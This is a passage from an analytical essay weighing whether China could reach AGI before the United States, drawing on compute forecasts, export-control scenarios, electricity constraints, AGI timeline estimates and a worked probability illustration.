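The assumption about a national project looks weaker. DeepSeek's reported 16,000 Huawei chips are a tiny part of the Chinese total, and no public evidence suggests that Beijing is pooling chips on the scale the scenario assumes. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

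The scenario's compute numbers come from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, with China holding about 12%. His production model follows TSMC and SK Hynix, so critics were partly right that he ignored Chinese chipmaking. But he accounted for Chinese chips when estimating each country's share, and he expected SMIC to expand while staying years behind in efficiency.

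The omission makes little difference to the world total. Dean projected that factories would make 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Chinese designers will probably supply 1.1 to 1.24 million that year, or about 5% as much. His forecast of 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025 was close to Epoch AI's count of about 20 million. A 12% share of that 18 million would give China 2.2 million, somewhat less than ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million.

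*Why America Wins* also compares poor and strict enforcement of export controls. If enforcement stays poor, AI Futures Project expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. If enforcement becomes strict, it expects a large lead in 2027 that lasts until at least 2035. The essay gives no odds for either outcome. The 2030 date now looks too early, because even in Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes less than a fifth as much compute in 2030 as Nvidia makes in 2028. China would need a huge supply of foreign chips to catch up by then.

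A newer forecast reaches a similar conclusion. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about European AI policy, draws on unpublished work by AI Futures Project and projects that China will have about 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031. It measures compute by the electricity that data centres use, which overstates China's share of computing power because its chips are less efficient. China now has 11.5% of the world total measured by electricity, but only 5% measured in H100-equivalents. If the efficiency gap stayed the same, 15% of the electricity in 2031 would mean about 6.5% of the computing power.

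### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects "transformative AI" to have arrived. In one, the United States tightens export controls and stops Chinese developers from distilling American models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic warns in the introduction that Chinese companies could overtake American ones, but this happens in neither scenario, and the paper gives no odds.

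Chip supply is central to Anthropic's argument. Anthropic cites McGuire's projections for Huawei and a study in which tighter controls leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China. Under the usual conversion from compute to delay, an elevenfold advantage corresponds to a lead of 11 to 20 months, roughly in line with Anthropic's range. But Chinese developers have so far stayed closer than this conversion predicts, partly by learning from American models. The longer lead Anthropic describes therefore depends on preventing that learning as well as on chips.

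*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, objects to the timetable in Anthropic's paper. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to surpass almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. The company now says 2028. If the date keeps moving, decisions made in 2026 will matter less than Anthropic claims, and later ones will matter more.

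| Forecast | Date | What it covers | Number | Role of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | January 2026 | A Chinese company overtakes the American leaders in 3 to 5 years | Under 20% | Main reason |
| Metaculus | 2025 | Who develops AGI first | 74% for three American companies | None stated |
| Manifold | November 2025 | First economy to grow more than 30% | US 38%, China 22% | None stated |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | China's lag through 2028 | 3 to 6 months | Central |
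| Anthropic | May 2026 | America's lead in 2028 | 12 to 24 months, or a few | Central |

### Why the date of AGI matters most

A developer that builds AGI in 2028 will use chips that already exist or that today's factories will make in the next year or so. Changes in Chinese chipmaking can't affect that supply much. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips in 2026 as Epoch AI forecasts, it would produce less than a tenth of Nvidia's compute. China could greatly improve its position before about 2030 only with foreign chips.

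China has more ways to catch up in the 2030s. CXMT could be making many times more HBM, and Chinese DUV machines might be good enough for 7 nm production, though EUV at scale will probably take until the late 2030s. AI Futures Project expects significant Chinese chip production in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if it becomes strict. The group says China will be "in a strong position" if AI doesn't begin to improve itself rapidly until the 2030s.

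The leaders' growth may also slow. Europe 2031 forecasts that by 2031 the world's AI compute will grow by a factor of only 1.25 a year, down from about 2.2 today, because there won't be enough EUV machines. If American compute grew at that slower rate while China's doubled every year, a sevenfold gap would close in about four years. If American compute kept growing at today's rate, the gap would widen.

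Forecasters disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally estimated a 65% chance of what Legg calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028. The same month, in a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

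The Metaculus forecast falls between them. In October 2026, its median forecast for AGI was November 2030, with a quarter of the probability before March 2028 and a quarter after October 2036. Four months earlier, the median was February 2033. Metaculus defines AGI as passing a fixed set of tests, which a system could pass before it can do essentially all cognitive work.

Stricter definitions push the date much later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts for AI that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If so, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of it coming by 2039, which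 implies an overall chance of only 20% by 2039. Chinese lithography therefore matters far more under these experts' forecasts than under Legg's.

### Electricity

A shortage of electricity could hold back the United States in the 2030s. Dean projected that American AI data centres would need about 50 gigawatts by the end of 2027, or around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. AI Futures Project thinks the United States can supply that much in time.

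Supplying enough electricity looks harder over the next few years. Europe 2031 projects 370 gigawatts of AI data centres worldwide by 2031, with a little under 70% of that, or about 255 gigawatts, in the United States. This equals 19% of the generating capacity that Dean expects the country to have in 2027. Going from 50 to 255 gigawatts in four years would take about 50 gigawatts a year. Dean expects total American generating capacity to grow only about half that fast between 2025 and 2027, and other customers will want some of the new supply.

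China has abundant and cheap electricity, as Anthropic acknowledges, but needs more chips to use it. Chinese AI hardware consumes about 2.3 times as much electricity as the world average for the same computing power, according to Europe 2031's figures. Cheap electricity makes that inefficiency easier to tolerate.

A shortage in the United States wouldn't necessarily help China. American companies could put their chips in other countries, and developers have already announced gigawatt-scale sites in the United Arab Emirates, India and Canada. China would gain most if the race depended on one enormous data centre in each country and China had enough good chips to fill its own.

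### How a compute lead could compound

AI research needs people to come up with ideas and computers to test them. Once AI systems do most of the research, a developer with more compute can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. Each improvement they find makes the next generation of AI researchers better. Anthropic argues that a compute advantage therefore becomes an algorithmic advantage.

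In Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, the leading American company uses about 6% of its compute to run a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. About 35% goes to experiments run by the copies. A rival with a seventh as much compute, divided in the same way, could run about 140,000 copies and give them a seventh as much compute for experiments.

Experiments can limit progress even when researchers are plentiful. In AI Futures Project's model, a research workforce 1,000 times as large, with every member as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25 times. If each doubling of researchers has the same effect, this implies that speed rises with the number of researchers to the power of 0.47. Suppose that compute for experiments has the remaining weight:

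> speed of research = researchers^0.47 × experiment compute^0.53

If two countries have the same number of human researchers but one has seven times as much compute, that country makes progress 7^0.53, or about 2.8, times as fast. If AI does the research, the extra compute also gives that country seven times as many researchers, so it makes progress seven times as fast. Automation therefore favours the country with more chips, although this simple calculation ignores that progress gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas.

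AI Futures Project uses its result to dismiss Chinese talent, saying that a two- to fourfold advantage in researchers "barely even registers". Under this formula, that is wrong while people still do the research, because four times as many researchers would make progress 1.9 times as fast, cutting the American advantage from 2.8 times to 1.5. The argument is much stronger after automation, when a few thousand extra people would add little to hundreds of thousands of automated researchers.

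Automating research also makes a short lag more serious. If an American company develops an AI that triples its pace of research six months before a Chinese company does, the American company makes 18 months of progress at the old pace in those six months. This affects who reaches AGI first only if AI takes over a large part of the research before AGI arrives. If the first system able to do that is already AGI, the speedup comes too late to affect who reaches it first.

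AI Futures Project thinks neither country can keep a large lead in methods because research secrets leak too easily. They spread through published papers, conversations with AI models, and staff who change jobs. Tighter security would slow the leaks, but the group expects some to continue through 2028. If the country that is behind learns each new method within months, having fewer researchers hurts it much less.

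### How a country with less compute could arrive first

China could gather its chips into one research project, while American companies use much of their compute to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used about half for research and training. Chips inside China totaled about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. If Beijing had put two-thirds of them into one research project, as in *AI 2027*, the project would have had 1.2 million, about 40% more than the 850,000 OpenAI used for research and training.

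The best argument for taking a Chinese lead seriously before 2030 is that Beijing could pool China's chips, but that opportunity is shrinking. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it quadrupled again in 2026, OpenAI would have about 3.4 million H100-equivalents for research. Two-thirds of the chips in China, including those Chinese designers are likely to add in 2026, would come to about 2 million. Beijing would also have to take chips from companies that are using them and combine types that don't work well together.

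American compute could become more concentrated too. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so an American government that felt threatened would have much more compute to bring together.

A breakthrough in methods could matter more than chips. If a Chinese developer found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, it could reach AGI before American companies understood what it had done. It would need to keep the method secret, because an American company that learned of it could apply it with far more compute. DeepSeek's R1 model looked like such a case in January 2025, when early reports put its training cost at $6 million. AI Futures Project says later analysis put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion and found that DeepSeek had bought large numbers of chips before export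 controls tightened.

If China stole the weights of the leading American model, the numbers it learned in training, it would close the gap at once. Stealing a finished AGI would still leave China second, so theft could change the order only if it happened earlier and China then completed AGI before the American company did. With a seventh as much compute, China would normally fall behind again. In *AI 2027*, China steals both weights and research secrets and still doesn't catch up. But stolen weights could let China reach AGI first if the United States paused after the theft.

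Chinese models were probably six months to a year behind American ones in mid-2026, so an American pause shorter than that wouldn't let China pass. Chinese developers would also have no newer American models to copy during a pause. American companies don't want to stop alone. eWeek's *Anthropic CEO* reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would accept a slower pace if Chinese companies agreed to it. Fudan University reads Anthropic's pause proposal as requiring developers in several countries to stop together, with a way to verify that they had.

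*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticises much of Amodei's September 2026 essay on pacing AI development but agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. A joint slowdown would mostly preserve the existing order, and forecasters don't expect a treaty soon. In August 2025 Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gave a 16% chance that both countries would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030. A law passed after an accident in the United States is a more likely way for the country to slow down alone.

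A war over Taiwan could also overturn the forecasts, since TSMC makes nearly all the logic dies for American AI chips. The United States would still have its existing chips, which by the end of 2026 would have roughly ten times the computing power of China's. China would need more than 20 years to match them if it kept making 1.2 million H100-equivalents a year, but only two or three years at the 12 to 18 million a year in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030. China would suffer from a war too, and Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

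### A worked illustration

No published model combines the date of AGI with chip policy, but the arithmetic is simple:

> chance that China is first = sum over all periods of (chance that AGI arrives in the period × chance that China is first if it does)

The figures below are an illustration. The chances of a Chinese lead are assumptions, chosen to rise as Chinese chip production grows.

| If AGI arrives | China first, tighter controls | China first, looser controls |
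|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 5% | 15% |
| 2030 to 2035 | 15% | 30% |
| After 2035 | 35% | 45% |

"Tighter" means Congress passes the pending measures and officials enforce them well. "Looser" means Nvidia is allowed to sell its current chips to China and Beijing lets companies buy them. Policy matters most from 2030 to 2035, when China could combine imported chips with its own growing production. It matters less after 2035 because Chinese factories would probably need fewer foreign machines.

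The three timelines loosely follow Legg, Metaculus in October 2026, and Erdil. With the middle timeline and tighter controls, the total is 0.4 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.3 × 35% = 17%.

| Timeline | Before 2030 | 2030 to 2035 | After 2035 | China first, tighter | China first, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 15% | 5% | 8% | 19% |
| Middle | 40% | 30% | 30% | 17% | 29% |
| Late | 20% | 20% | 60% | 25% | 36% |

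China's chance of reaching AGI first is about 17 percentage points higher on the late timeline than on the early one under either policy, while loosening controls adds about 11 points on any timeline. The date of AGI therefore affects these estimates more than the policy does, and opinions about the date change quickly. Metaculus's June 2026 forecast corresponds to chances of roughly 30%, 30% and 40% that AGI arrives in each of the three periods. Using those figures raises China's chance under tighter controls from 17% to 20%.

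The result depends most on the 15% chance given to China before 2030 under looser controls, which could easily be too low. In IFP's baseline for selling China a current Nvidia chip, the United States gets only 2.4 times as much new compute as China. A Chinese national project could then have more compute than any single American company. If China's chance before 2030 were therefore 30%, its total chance on the early timeline with looser controls would be 31%. Loosening controls would then add 23 percentage points on that timeline, more than any change of date in the table. Someone who expects AGI very soon therefore has good reason to care about sales of finished chips, even if Chinese factories hardly matter by then.

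### The case for a Chinese lead and the case against

One argument that China could reach AGI first is that its models are already close to the leading American ones. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap "narrow and fragile" in *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* (Chan and Castillo, 2026). A developer six months behind could take the lead after one major setback for the leader, such as a long pause, or one major success of its own, such as a breakthrough that it keeps secret. The Chinese government can also order companies to share chips, which the US government would find difficult. If AGI takes until the mid-2030s, China may have enough memory, machines and electricity to compete on compute as well.

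However, Chinese developers have stayed close with the help of foreign chips and American models, and both are becoming harder to get. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they would struggle to match American spending even without export controls. Staying close behind is also easier than taking the lead, and automated AI research would favor the side with more compute at the stage that decides the race. On this view, China's best chance comes in the 2030s, but an American company will probably have built AGI by then.

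The two sides disagree on the date and on how much of China's progress is its own. Anthropic says Chinese companies kept up by using smuggled or rented chips and copying from American models. If Anthropic is right, the gap between American and Chinese developers should grow in 2027 as new limits on both practices take effect. If the gap stays at about six months, Chinese developers are better at using scarce compute than Anthropic thinks.

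Forecasters also disagree about whether Beijing is pursuing AGI. ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* sets out a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The believer points to China's 2014 chip fund and the government's 2017 goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The sceptic accepts that China's leaders are committed to AI but doubts that this means AGI. The government's aim affects how it would distribute chips. A government that mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals and phones has good reason to spread them among many companies, while one that believed AGI was near would have reason to put them all in one place. Observers would probably see this concentration in satellite images and chip deliveries before they saw evidence of it in any model.
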